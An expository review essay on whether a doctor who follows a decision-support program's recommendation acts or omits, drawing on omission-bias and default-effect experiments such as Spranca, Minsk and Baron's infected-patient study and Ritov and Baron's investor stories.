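# Whether following an algorithmic recommendation counts as an omission or an action

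## When a doctor treats because a program advised it

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal or greater harm from an omission, when the person's intentions and knowledge are the same in both cases. Psychologists have studied it since about 1990, mostly with stories in which the action and the omission are easy to tell apart. They are harder to tell apart when software advises doctors and judges. A person who follows a program's recommendation may feel that they merely didn't interfere, even if following it meant giving a drug or operating. Whether that person acted or only let something happen is partly a psychological question and partly a philosophical one, and it is of some interest to courts too.

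In one of the early experiments on omission bias, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*) described a doctor whose patient has an unusual, short-lived infection. Untreated, the infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure will certainly prevent that damage but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. The patient has left the decision to the doctor.

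Suppose a program now reads the patient's record and displays advice to perform the procedure. The doctor already knew both figures, and the program has no other information. She therefore learns nothing new about the patient from the advice, and if it changes how she sees the choice, it does so for some reason other than a change in her estimate of the risks.

The advice is good because treatment lowers the overall risk of brain damage. Among a hundred such patients, about 20 will have brain damage if the doctor treats none of them and about 15 if she treats them all. But these are mostly different people. If the two risks are independent, 12 of the 15 whom the procedure injures would have come through the infection unharmed. A doctor who treats therefore risks injuring someone who would have been fine, and omission bias makes people reluctant to cause this kind of harm.

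### Two ways of doing nothing

The doctor can treat or not treat, and the program can advise either. Holding the patient and the risks fixed gives four cases.

| | Program recommends the procedure | Program recommends leaving the patient alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor performs the procedure** (15% risk) | Follows by acting: intervenes on the patient, keeps to the advice | Overrides by acting: intervenes on the patient, departs from the advice |
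| **Doctor withholds the procedure** (20% risk) | Overrides by omitting: leaves the patient alone, departs from the advice | Follows by omitting: leaves the patient alone, keeps to the advice |

When the program recommends leaving the patient alone, the meaning of "doing nothing" is clear enough, because a doctor who withholds the procedure neither touches the patient nor departs from the advice.

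When the program recommends the procedure, the two meanings of "not intervening" conflict. A doctor who treats the patient could claim she didn't intervene because she followed the program's advice. A doctor who withholds treatment could claim the same because she left the patient alone, even though she went against the program.

One program can produce both situations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives the example of software that recommends a single course for each patient with chronic low back pain, either conservative management or referral to a surgical specialist. A doctor who accepts every recommendation will hold off on surgery for some patients and refer others to a specialist.

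*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) also classifies cases by both the recommendation and the decision, but it labels the options "safe" and "risky". In its medical example, the safe option is to order a test, which is an action. The labels therefore don't show whether a doctor who followed the advice acted or refrained, which is the distinction that matters here.

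"Doing nothing" is ambiguous even when no program has given advice. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *OMIT the Action* while testing language models for omission bias. In one of their scenarios, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. He either waits for your instruction or will go ahead unless you stop him. If you stay out of it, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues call staying out of it agent-level inaction, and they call it outcome-level inaction when the deed doesn't happen. In their surgery example, an adviser who would let a scheduled operation go ahead but wouldn't arrange an unscheduled one favours agent-level inaction both times, with opposite results for the same patient.

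The two versions of the deer story differ in what will happen if the agent does not intervene, which Lee and colleagues call the default trajectory. The program in the running example does not change that trajectory. After the advice appears, nothing happens to the patient until the doctor orders the procedure, and if she goes home without ordering it, the infection runs its course. (Some systems carry out their own proposals unless a person stops them, and these need to be considered separately.) So by the test that Lee and colleagues use, treating is an action whatever the program recommends. The claim that the doctor did nothing when she followed the advice would need some other justification.

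### The terms

An *action*, or commission, is doing something that brings about an outcome. An *omission* is knowingly not doing something one could have done. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency medicine, gives the example of a physician who is unsure whether to give a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with a mild stroke. Giving the drug is an action that may cause a bleed, while withholding it is an omission that may let the stroke cause damage. A physician who had never heard of the drug would not be omitting it in this sense, because an omission has to be knowing.

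The words baseline, status quo and default are easy to confuse because in simple cases they all refer to the same option. A *baseline* is the option someone compares a choice to, and the choice counts as a departure from it. *Status-quo and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) retells a story about two investors. George switched his shares from one company to another and would have been $1,200 better off if he had kept them. Paul thought about switching but kept his shares, and would have been $1,200 better off if he had switched. People expect George to feel worse. A natural explanation is that George measures his loss from the shares he used to own, so keeping them is his baseline.

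The *status quo* is the state of affairs before the choice, such as Paul's existing shareholding. The *default* is what happens if the person does nothing. For Paul the two are the same, because his shares stay where they are if he does nothing. They differ for a patient who takes a daily tablet on a prescription that has to be renewed. The status quo is being on the drug, but if the doctor does nothing the tablets run out, so the default is coming off it.

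In the running example, the status quo is an infected, untreated patient, and the default is that the infection takes its course. The program's advice changes neither, but it could change the baseline, because the baseline depends on what the doctor compares her choice with. McLaughlin and Spiess write that a decision-maker may view a recommendation "as a default action" and see a downside to deviating from it. In this report's terms, such a recommendation is a baseline and not a default, because the procedure won't happen unless the doctor acts, however strongly she feels that it is expected.

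A *prediction* is an algorithm's estimate of what will happen, and a *recommendation* is its statement of what to do. The FDA guidance gives examples of both: software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, and software that recommends a specific antibiotic. Under the guidance, a recommendation is meant to inform a clinician's decision and is not intended "to replace or direct" the clinician's judgment. But the guidance doesn't keep predictions and recommendations separate, because it lists the cardiovascular risk score among software that provides a single recommendation.

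Doctors also have trouble with this boundary. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display to help trauma teams decide on blood transfusion and brain surgery for injured children. Of the 19 physicians they surveyed, 17 wanted the system to show recommended interventions and 15 wanted it to show the probability that the patient would receive one. In later interviews, some physicians found a risk level alone hard to use. One said they would react to "medium risk" by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

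Other doctors may infer a recommendation when the program doesn't give one. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a doctor who takes a high risk score as advice to order a test. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports some experimental evidence of a similar response. An AI system wrongly classified certain patients as highly sensitive to a treatment, and physicians gave those patients the treatment more often. This happened in one experiment where the treatment worked equally well for everybody and in another where it didn't work at all. The label was a claim about the patients, and the physicians may simply have believed it, but in practice it worked like an instruction to treat. The program in the running example states its recommendation outright, so this complication doesn't arise there.

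*Following* a recommendation means choosing the recommended option, and *overriding* it means choosing a different one, whether or not the choice requires doing anything. If a program recommends a procedure, a doctor who performs it follows the recommendation. A doctor who leaves the patient alone overrides it, even though she may not have to do anything.

These definitions don't account for why someone chose as they did. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians who saw an AI's treatment recommendation chose the same treatment about 42% of the time. Clinicians chose it 33% of the time without seeing the recommendation, so much of the agreement in that study would probably have happened anyway.

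*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) classifies people by how a recommendation affects their decisions, comparing what they would do under each possible message, including no message. Someone who would make the same decision in every case ignores the recommendation, and someone who would always choose the option the algorithm advises against defies it. In these terms, a doctor who would have treated the infection whatever the message ignores the advice to treat, even though she follows it in the sense used here. Both descriptions are useful because a doctor might rely on the advice for reassurance without having needed it to decide.

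### What it is, how it feels and how others see it

Whether following a recommendation is an omission depends on what the doctor did, what would have happened otherwise, and which of these facts should count. Her own impression of whether she acted doesn't settle the question, because people can be wrong about whether they did something, especially when the answer affects how much they have to blame themselves.

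How it feels to follow a recommendation is a psychological question about *felt responsibility*, the degree to which the decision-maker regards the outcome as her own doing. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, an AI confirmed one clinician's first assessment. The clinician's choice stayed the same, but the clinician reported that the confirmation "made me feel better about that decision".

People can also feel less responsible while the physical task stays much the same. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and chose how to rescue it from critical situations. An AI system left each person with six, four, two or one selectable actions. Those with one action still had to select or reject it, but they felt less morally responsible for a crash than those with more options. The doctor's position is quite different, because a recommendation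 doesn't remove options as greying out a button does. Still, the result suggests that people can press a button without fully seeing themselves as the one who acted.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice trials, including one about a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of the mock jurors sided with the patient, a larger share than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The radiologist's failure towards the patient was an omission in both versions, so the distinction between actions and omissions can't explain the gap. The AI's flag may have made the failure look like a departure from advice, or it may just have convinced jurors that the bleed was detectable. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a randomized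 trial, people rated a fictional physician's decision as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, and also if it was standard care.

Concern about how others will judge a decision can change what a doctor does without changing how responsible she feels. The physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, particularly one that the patient's electronic record would preserve. A doctor with this worry might perform the procedure to protect herself and still consider any brain damage entirely her own doing. An observer couldn't distinguish her from a doctor who performed it feeling that she was merely letting the advice stand. Even if doctors often follow recommendations, that is therefore only weak evidence that following one feels like an omission.

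A program's advice may change which option omission bias favours. Without a program, the bias inclines the doctor to leave the infection alone and accept the 20% risk, because she would have caused any damage from the procedure. Suppose the program now recommends the procedure. If her baseline is still the untreated patient, treating is the departure and the bias still inclines her against it. If the advice has become her baseline, withholding treatment is the departure, and the same bias inclines her to treat. In this second possibility, called *reclassification*, the presence of a recommendation leads her to experience following it as inaction, even though she performs the procedure herself. Here that would lead her to the option with the lower risk, but if the program had wrongly recommended a procedure with a 25% risk, the bias would push her just as strongly towards the more dangerous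 option.

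## What omission bias is and which baseline it assumes

Advice can change whether a choice counts as an action or an omission only if omission bias depends on a baseline that advice can shift. The classic experiments can't show whether advice shifts it, because their subjects received none. They are still the best guide to how strong the bias is and what might cause it.

### The flu vaccine

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that threatens children under three. One child in ten will catch the flu and one in a hundred of those will die, or 10 deaths per 10,000 children. A vaccine fully protects against the flu but might have side effects that are sometimes fatal. Subjects saw a list of possible death rates among vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, and ticked those at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old.

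Someone who only wanted to minimise the child's risk of dying would tick every option up to 9. The average cut-off was about 5.5, so on average people would accept the vaccine only if it carried at most a little over half the risk of the disease. The average was similar (5.75) when they were asked whether they would support a law requiring vaccination.

Answers varied widely around the average, with some subjects accepting no risk from the vaccine and others accepting up to 9 or 10. It's hard to say how common the bias was. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most subjects in their studies showed no bias, but *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reported that most subjects in one of those experiments had answered well below 9.

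Other versions of the story help show what put people off. In one, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of the flu. The average cut-off rose to about 7.1, even though any given death rate still meant the same number of deaths. In another, the vaccine itself gave some children a fatal flu, and the cut-off was 5.2, close to the original figure. So people objected more when the injection caused the death, and it made little difference to them whether the child died of flu or of something else.

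The bias also shrank sharply when Ritov and Baron specified that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. This fits the running example, where most patients the procedure injures would have come through the infection unharmed.

### The tennis player and the train

In Spranca and colleagues' first experiment, 57 students judged John, a club tennis player who is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final and wants to harm him. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing.

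Of the 57 students, 37 rated each omission as less bad than either corresponding action, and one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, a witness protects a neighbour by either lying to the police or keeping quiet. Here 39 students judged silence less harshly than lying, and none judged it more harshly. Students who rated the action and the omission differently put them about 28 points apart on average, on a 100-point scale.

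John's harmful action is a recommendation, but the students were judging John, who gave it. Lendl, who followed it, was the victim and knew nothing about the pepper. The story therefore doesn't show how people judge someone who knowingly follows advice that may harm a third person.

People who act often intend harm more strongly than people who stand by, and this alone could justify judging them more harshly. To control for this, Spranca and colleagues rewrote the story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of 36 new subjects, 33 saw John's intention as the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still thought speaking was worse, and none thought silence was worse. The bias persisted, but in a smaller share of people. The drop may not be entirely due to intention, since the researchers also left out whether Lendl fell ill and changed how they asked the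 question.

The same subjects then considered Sam, a mechanic who notices a train rolling towards some workers and can switch it to another track, where there are also workers. Of the 32 who gave usable rankings, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two men to three than to let it roll on towards three, and none thought the reverse. Ten thought it better to switch the train from three men to two than to let it roll on towards two, but nine thought it worse. One subject explained, "If I do nothing, it's not exactly me who did it."

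### The infected patient

The running example comes from Spranca and colleagues' fourth experiment. They asked 48 subjects to rate both options, treating and doing nothing, on a scale from -100 to 100. Each subject took the role of the physician, then of the patient, then of an official deciding for many patients (or the same roles in reverse). Each also rated a version with the risks swapped, in which treating carried the 20% risk and doing nothing the 15% risk. These are the average ratings for the physician:

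| | 15% risk of brain damage | 20% risk of brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Treating** | 53.4 | -51.5 |
| **Doing nothing** | 62.9 | -38.0 |

Doing nothing received the higher rating at both levels of risk. The gap averaged 16 points across the three roles, ranging from about 11 for the physician to 23 for the official.

The amount of risk mattered far more. In the version used in the running example, subjects rated treating (53.4) about 91 points above doing nothing (-38.0), so on average they clearly thought the doctor should treat. Few subjects let the bias reverse their choice. Subjects preferred the more harmful omission in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) and, when the risks were swapped, the more harmful action in 3 of 144 (2%). One subject who preferred the riskier omission conceded that treating was slightly safer "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

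If doctors resemble these subjects, most would perform the procedure without any program. Shifting the baseline would then change the decision for only a minority, though it might change how a larger number felt about it. The shift could matter more where the two risks are closer.

### Three explanations

In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed *norm theory*, according to which people react more strongly to an event if its causes seem abnormal. Actions tend to seem more abnormal than omissions because it's easier to imagine not doing something one did than doing something one didn't do. A bad outcome should therefore feel worse after an action than after an omission, and a good outcome should feel better.

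Baron and Ritov (1994) found some support for norm theory. They asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended up with the same profit or loss, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the other choice would have turned out better, 42 students thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better, but only 24 thought so when the other choice would have turned out worse. But norm theory can't explain why anyone would prefer a 20% risk to a 15% one, because it implies that people should give extra credit to an action that leads to the better result.

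*Loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, does better here. Suppose the doctor's baseline is leaving the patient alone and she weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains. The procedure removes a 20-point risk of damage from the infection, which is a gain, and adds a 15-point risk of damage from the procedure, which is a loss. Its value to her is

20 − 15λ,

which is negative if λ is greater than 4/3. A doctor who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains gets 20 − 30 = −10 and leaves the patient alone.

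If performing the procedure becomes her baseline, withholding it removes a 15-point risk and adds a 20-point one, so withholding is worth 15 − 20λ. This is negative for anyone who weighs losses at least as heavily as gains, so she performs the procedure. At λ = 2 she would even accept a procedure with a 25% risk, because withholding it would be worth 25 − 40 = −15. On this explanation, moving the baseline could reverse the decision, whether towards the safer option or the riskier one.

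The simple version of loss aversion doesn't fit all the results. In the vaccine study, a person who tolerates at most 5.5 deaths to avoid 10 is weighing losses about 1.8 times as heavily as gains. Someone with that weight should also refuse the procedure, since 20 − 27 is negative, but few of Spranca and colleagues' subjects refused it. The two studies used different people and different questions, which may account for some of the discrepancy. Loss aversion also can't explain the people who would accept no risk from the vaccine, unless they gave no weight to the lives it saved.

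There is little direct evidence that people use the omission as their baseline. Spranca and colleagues reasoned that a person's baseline should get a rating of zero, neither good nor bad. Excluding cases where a subject rated both options zero, omissions got a zero in 18 of 288 cases and actions in 7. The difference fits an omission baseline, but zeros were rare for both.

Many subjects had a simpler explanation, that omissions don't cause outcomes. When Spranca and colleagues asked about this in the tennis story, 22 of the 26 students who showed the bias and gave clear answers said that John played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this was a good reason for judging him more harshly. One student wrote that the silent John doesn't plant the seed but "just lets it grow". The vaccine results fit this explanation, since people tolerated more deaths when the vaccine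 failed to prevent them than when it caused them.

Spranca and colleagues thought this was a mistake. They argued that the relevant question for a decision is whether another option would have led to a different outcome, and Lendl would have stayed well if John had warned him. They then separately tested some of the features that make an omission seem less causal, such as the absence of bodily movement.

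If people judge by causation, advice shouldn't help the doctor much. Her procedure causes the brain damage whether or not a program suggested it, although she might see the program as a further cause. Advice could matter more under norm theory, because a recommendation could make treatment the normal choice.

Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why inaction should be the normal option. What counts as normal can depend on a person's past behaviour, on what the situation leads people to expect, or on social norms. They describe a 2002 study by Zeelenberg and colleagues in which the decision followed an earlier loss, so people expected some action. The usual tendency to regret actions more than omissions weakened and even reversed. This is evidence that a loss can move the baseline,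 but a recommendation might not have the same effect.

### Scenarios without an adviser

In all these studies, the story defines what counts as doing nothing. The train is already rolling down one track when Sam notices it, and Lendl has ordered the dressing before John decides to keep quiet. In the version of the vaccine study about a law, Ritov and Baron told subjects that without the law, the vaccine would not be offered and 10 children in 10,000 would die of the flu. In the medical story, no colleague, guideline or program recommends either option.

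Subjects may therefore have favoured doing nothing because they dislike harming a patient by intervening, or because they dislike departing from what seems expected. The experiment can't separate these motives. (Ritov and Baron did separate inaction from the status quo in 1992, which is a different distinction.)

Real vaccination decisions more closely resemble decisions made with a recommendation. According to Ritov and Baron, Pennsylvania and other US states required vaccination by law unless a physician thought it dangerous for the child. A parent who refused was not acting on the child, but was going against what the law required.

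*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who resisted the vaccine were more likely to show omission bias in hypothetical choices. MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015) reports that parents who objected to the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus would on average accept no more than 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from a vaccine that prevented 10 deaths per 10,000 from flu.

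So complying with an official expectation doesn't always feel like doing nothing. This is only weak evidence against reclassification, because the magazine's readers weren't typical parents, and people who reject an authority's advice may never have used it as a baseline. A doctor who trusts her program might respond differently.

Her job could also make a difference. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work from 1989 in which people showed the opposite bias, towards acting, when the decision-maker was in a position of responsibility. If this holds for doctors, some may see treating as the normal course before any program recommends it.

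### Replications and a dispute

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories in a preregistered study of 313 people recruited online. Each student in the original experiment compared all the endings side by side, and critics had suspected that the bias depended on this. Jamison and colleagues showed each person only one ending per story.

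The bias still appeared, with people rating harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story, which are moderate effects. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an action. These awards measure what a wrongdoer should pay rather than felt responsibility, though Jamison and colleagues call them a measure of responsibility.

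In the new design, people who saw only one ending also thought that John and the witness intended the harm more when they acted than when they didn't. Some of the difference in blame may therefore come from a perceived difference in intention, which wouldn't count as omission bias on the strict definition. The study also didn't repeat the medical experiment, so it supports the claim about judging wrongdoers better than the claim about choosing treatments.

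Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the bias remained after most corrections for this.

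In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue that researchers had used "omission bias" to refer to both choosing omissions and judging other people's omissions leniently. They propose that people choose omissions because others judge omissions leniently. A doctor might then prefer an omission because she expects others to condemn it less, and advice would affect her choice by changing how she expects them to judge it.

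The main challenge to the vaccination studies came from Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease carried balanced risks. If people generally preferred inaction, most should have refused, but a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate.

They also argued that earlier ways of measuring the bias had made reluctance look more common than it was. One of Ritov and Baron's experiments gives some support for this. Its 40 subjects were told how many children in 100,000 the vaccine would kill and asked how deadly the flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10, the average answer was 2,584, about 258 times as many. When it killed 1,000, the average was 10,693, only about 11 times as many. A few extreme answers can raise an average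 like this, and it's hard to believe that many people's views about the relative badness of the two kinds of death are so unstable.

Connolly and Reb thought people were trying to avoid regret. Some expected to feel worse if the vaccine harmed the child, others if the disease did, and they chose accordingly. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. If Connolly and Reb are right, a recommendation could influence a doctor by changing which mistake she expects to regret more, without making her feel that she did nothing.

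Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data. They still found omission bias using what they considered appropriate methods, but conceded that people differ widely and that some have a bias towards action. They argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority show it. This seems a fair answer to the finding that most people would vaccinate, since refusals by a minority can still do considerable harm.

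Their results give less support to reclassification. They found a bias towards whatever is normal, but it was small and couldn't explain omission bias. Omission bias seemed to depend largely on whether a person caused the harm directly or indirectly, more than on whether they acted. A doctor who performs a recommended procedure causes any resulting brain damage as directly as one who performs it unprompted, so most of her reluctance should remain. Advice could still affect her choice through the smaller bias towards what is normal, and an explicit recommendation from a program she trusts may be a stronger signal of what is normal than anything in those experiments.

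## Inaction, the status quo and going along with a proposal

In the early experiments on omission bias, doing nothing usually also meant keeping things as they were. Paul did nothing and kept the shares he had started with, while George acted and gave his up. George might therefore feel worse because he acted or because he no longer had what he started with. In 1992 Ritov and Baron separated these explanations by adding an investment manager, who proposed a change that would go ahead unless the client objected. Their study examined inaction and the status quo rather than advice, but it is the closest early study of how it feels to go along with someone else's proposal.

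### Four investors

Frank owns shares in Company B, and his manager asks whether he would object to switching to Company A. Frank doesn't object, and the switch goes ahead. Henry already owns shares in Company A, and his manager asks whether he would object to switching to Company B. Henry objects, so he keeps his shares. Like Paul and George, both men end the year with shares in Company A and find that they would have been $1,200 better off with Company B.

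Twenty subjects ranked the four investors by how bad they would feel. These are the average ranks, where 1 means feeling worst and 4 means feeling best:

| Investor | Manager's proposal | What he did | His shares | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paul** | None | Nothing | Stayed the same | 3.35 |
| **George** | None | Switched | Changed | 2.05 |
| **Frank** | Switch | Nothing | Changed | 2.20 |
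| **Henry** | Switch | Objected | Stayed the same | 1.40 |

Subjects expected Henry to feel worse than Frank, although he should feel better if regret comes from giving up the status quo. They also ranked people in four similar stories, about a flight, a university course, a job and a taxi route. Across all five stories, 14 subjects more often ranked the person who objected as feeling worse than the person who stayed silent, and 4 more often ranked them the other way. Ritov and Baron concluded that acting, rather than the change itself, makes the regret stronger.

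They compared Frank with Henry, who was just as close to the better result, because comparing Frank with George would have been unfair. Frank only had to say no to get the better result, which makes that result easy to imagine, and according to norm theory this alone should make him feel worse.

But Henry spoke up and rejected a proposal, while Frank did neither, and Henry might feel worse for either reason. Henry's manager also turned out to have made a good proposal, while Frank's manager made a bad one, so Frank has someone else to blame.

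The other stories help a little with the last problem. In the flight and course stories, the change is made for bureaucratic reasons, so nobody advises the passenger or the student that it would be good for them. Subjects still expected the people who objected to feel worse, by 0.45 and 0.40 of a rank, compared with 0.80 in the shares story. The gap was largest (0.90) in the job story, where a company transfers a group of workers, also without advice. So the effect doesn't depend on rejecting an expert's opinion, though it could still depend on rejecting a proposal.

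Neither Frank nor Paul did anything, yet subjects expected Frank to feel much worse than Paul, and nearly as bad as George. Some of this may be because Frank's shares changed. Ritov and Baron suggest it is also because a proposal has to be accepted or rejected at a particular moment, which makes the other option seem closer. A doctor who receives a recommendation is in a similar position. If Ritov and Baron are right, advice might make a bad outcome feel worse whichever option she chose, and following it wouldn't give her the comfort that Paul gets from having left things alone.

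All of this rests on 20 people's guesses about how someone else would feel after his own loss. No one in the stories harms another person, whereas the doctor might.

### Who acted, Frank or Henry?

In their 2020 review, Feldman and colleagues classify the two men the other way round. They treat the manager's proposal as a default set by an outside authority. They label Frank's choice to follow the default "action/switch" because his shares changed, and Henry's choice to depart from it "inaction/no-switch" because his shares didn't.

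By the definitions used here, Henry is the one who acted, since the switch would have gone ahead if he had said nothing. But the other reading has some basis, because Feldman and colleagues count a default among the things that can make an option normal. They also conjecture that in a society that expects a lot of action, people may see an action as inaction because it falls short of what they expect, which is close to reclassification.

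They do cite one relevant experiment, by Feldman and Wong (2018), about whether to put more money into a project that is going badly. Either continuing or pulling out could count as the action. When the researchers explicitly described one of them as the action, people became more inclined to choose it. This preference for action is the opposite of omission bias. Feldman and colleagues think it arises because people who receive bad news feel that they ought to do something.

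### Choosing when a change is already coming

Ritov and Baron's second experiment measured choices instead of feelings. Fifty subjects chose between options that were each better in one respect, such as two insurance policies with different deductibles (what the customer pays before the insurer pays anything) and different co-insurance rates (the customer's share of the remaining cost). Before choosing, they adjusted one option until it seemed as good as the other.

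They then made each choice in nine versions, which differed in which option the person already had, if any, and which option they would get by doing nothing. In some versions, the person would keep the current policy unless they asked for a change, while in others the policy would change unless they objected.

When two versions differed only in which option required action, people made the same choice both times in about three quarters of the comparisons. In the rest, either the requirement to act changed their choice or they were being inconsistent, and 72% of these conflicting choices favoured inaction. Changing which option was the status quo also altered about a quarter of the choices, but only 51% of those favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce. So people preferred doing nothing even when it meant losing what they had.

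The third experiment supports the same conclusion. When subjects stated how good one option would have to be to match the other, a task that doesn't involve acting or refraining, it made no difference whether either option was the status quo. But when they had to decide whether to object to a change, they tended to let it happen.

Ritov and Baron reject the explanation that people in their second experiment just didn't like to reverse someone else's suggestion. If that were the main reason, the bias should have been clearly weaker when there was no planned change to reverse. In some versions, the person had neither option to begin with, and one of the two would come about if the person did nothing. In these versions, 67% of the conflicting choices favored inaction, compared with 71% in the versions that had a status quo, where each comparison included a change that the person could stop by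 objecting. The difference was not statistically significant.

This is a good reason to think omission bias can occur without a suggestion. It isn't evidence that suggestions have no effect of their own, because the experiment never included a suggestion that people had to act to follow.

### Silent and active following

Frank follows his manager's proposal by saying nothing, which can be called *silent following*. The doctor in the running example has to perform the procedure herself, which is *active following*. In Ritov and Baron's experiments, people always go along with a proposed change by saying nothing. Their first experiment therefore supports the claim that objecting feels worse than silent consent, but it doesn't show that active following feels like inaction.

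Testing that would require a case in which a manager recommends a switch but can't make it without the client's signature. Suppose Anna signs and Ben doesn't, and each would have been $1,200 better off with the other choice. Anna should feel worse than Ben if acting makes people feel worse, whereas Ben should feel worse if the cause is going against a proposal. Comparing Frank with Henry can't separate the two explanations, because Henry acted and went against a proposal, while Frank did neither.

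It would also help to compare Anna with George, who switched without any advice. If Anna felt better than he did, the recommendation must have eased the regret of acting, perhaps because she could blame her manager even though she knew she had signed the order herself.

Ritov and Baron suggest a third arrangement, requiring a decision either way. A program could do this by making the doctor accept or reject its recommendation before she can continue. She could then no longer respond by doing nothing, though accepting might still leave her with a procedure to perform. In their second experiment, 62% of conflicting choices favoured the status quo when both options required action, compared with 49% when it was possible to do nothing. So when people can't simply refrain, they may use the status quo as their baseline instead.

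### More than one baseline

Schweitzer found stronger evidence for a separate status quo bias in *Disentangling status-quo and omission effects* (1994). As Baron and Ritov describe the results, people favoured omissions when neither option was the status quo, and the status quo when neither option was an omission. If people can have these two preferences independently, they might also have a third, for whatever somebody recommends, but Schweitzer's results don't show whether they do.

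Baron and Ritov compared the first two preferences in a medical setting in 1994. They asked 89 people to imagine taking a drug for high cholesterol and to rate staying on it and switching to another. In some cases the patient had to choose one or the other. In others the pharmacy would keep supplying the current drug automatically unless the patient asked the doctor to change the prescription.

With the automatic supply, 44% of subjects tended to rate doing nothing above switching when both led to the same cholesterol level, and 22% did the reverse. When the patient had to choose, 30% tended to favour staying and 25% switching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were similar when subjects imagined being the physician instead of the patient.

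In this experiment, a patient who "does nothing" keeps taking tablets. Staying on the drug counts as an omission in the experimenters' sense because the supply continues without a new decision, even though taking the tablets involves bodily movement. The questionnaire also called this option "do nothing", which may have helped it count as one. But this depended on an arrangement that was already running. A program that recommends a procedure doesn't set up such an arrangement, so the doctor still has to start the procedure.

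It's less clear which option the subjects used as their baseline. If they measured from the omission, switching should look like a gain when it leads to the better result and a loss when it leads to the worse one. The two ratings together should then be higher when switching is the better option, and they were. Baron and Ritov found no significant effect of this kind for the status quo. However, zero ratings, which Spranca and colleagues had taken as a sign of the baseline, were hardly more common for omissions than for actions. Subjects more often gave them to whichever option left the patient's cholesterol closer to its current level. They may have been comparing the options with more than one thing, or zero ratings may be a poor test of the baseline.

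Another of their experiments shows why a shift in choices needs careful interpretation. They told 41 people that 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children would die of flu in the coming year, and varied the current death rate. Subjects were more willing to vaccinate when the current rate was higher, even though the prediction stayed the same. The current rate appeared to be acting as a baseline.

Baron and Ritov then gave a similar task to 29 new people and asked them to explain their answers. Sixteen showed the effect, and six of those gave reasons suggesting that they had used the current rate to judge next year's risk. One wrote that the vaccine seemed safer "despite predictions". Six others mentioned the current rate without explaining why it mattered. At least some of the apparent baseline effect therefore came from people's beliefs about the risk.

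The same could happen with a recommendation. A doctor who knows that the program has no extra information might still suspect that it has detected something. If she then becomes more willing to perform the procedure, her baseline may not have changed.

### Are recommendations like defaults?

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. The experiments showed that people tend to read a default as a recommendation, because the choice of default can reveal what policymakers think. If a government registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, for example, people may infer that it thinks they should donate. This is part of the reason people stay with defaults.

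It also complicates Ritov and Baron's argument about suggestions. In the versions without a status quo, one option would still happen if the person did nothing. Subjects might have assumed that somebody had picked it for a reason. If so, these versions contained an implied suggestion, and some of the 67% could reflect reluctance to go against it.

Implied advice explains only part of the effect of defaults, though. *Default as advice?* reports a survey experiment in which 1,076 people in the Netherlands made hypothetical decisions about their pension funds' investments and interest rate risk. When an option wasn't preselected, 45% to 50% chose it. Preselecting it raised that share by 19 to 28 percentage points, and still raised it by 11 to 22 points when the researchers removed the implied advice.

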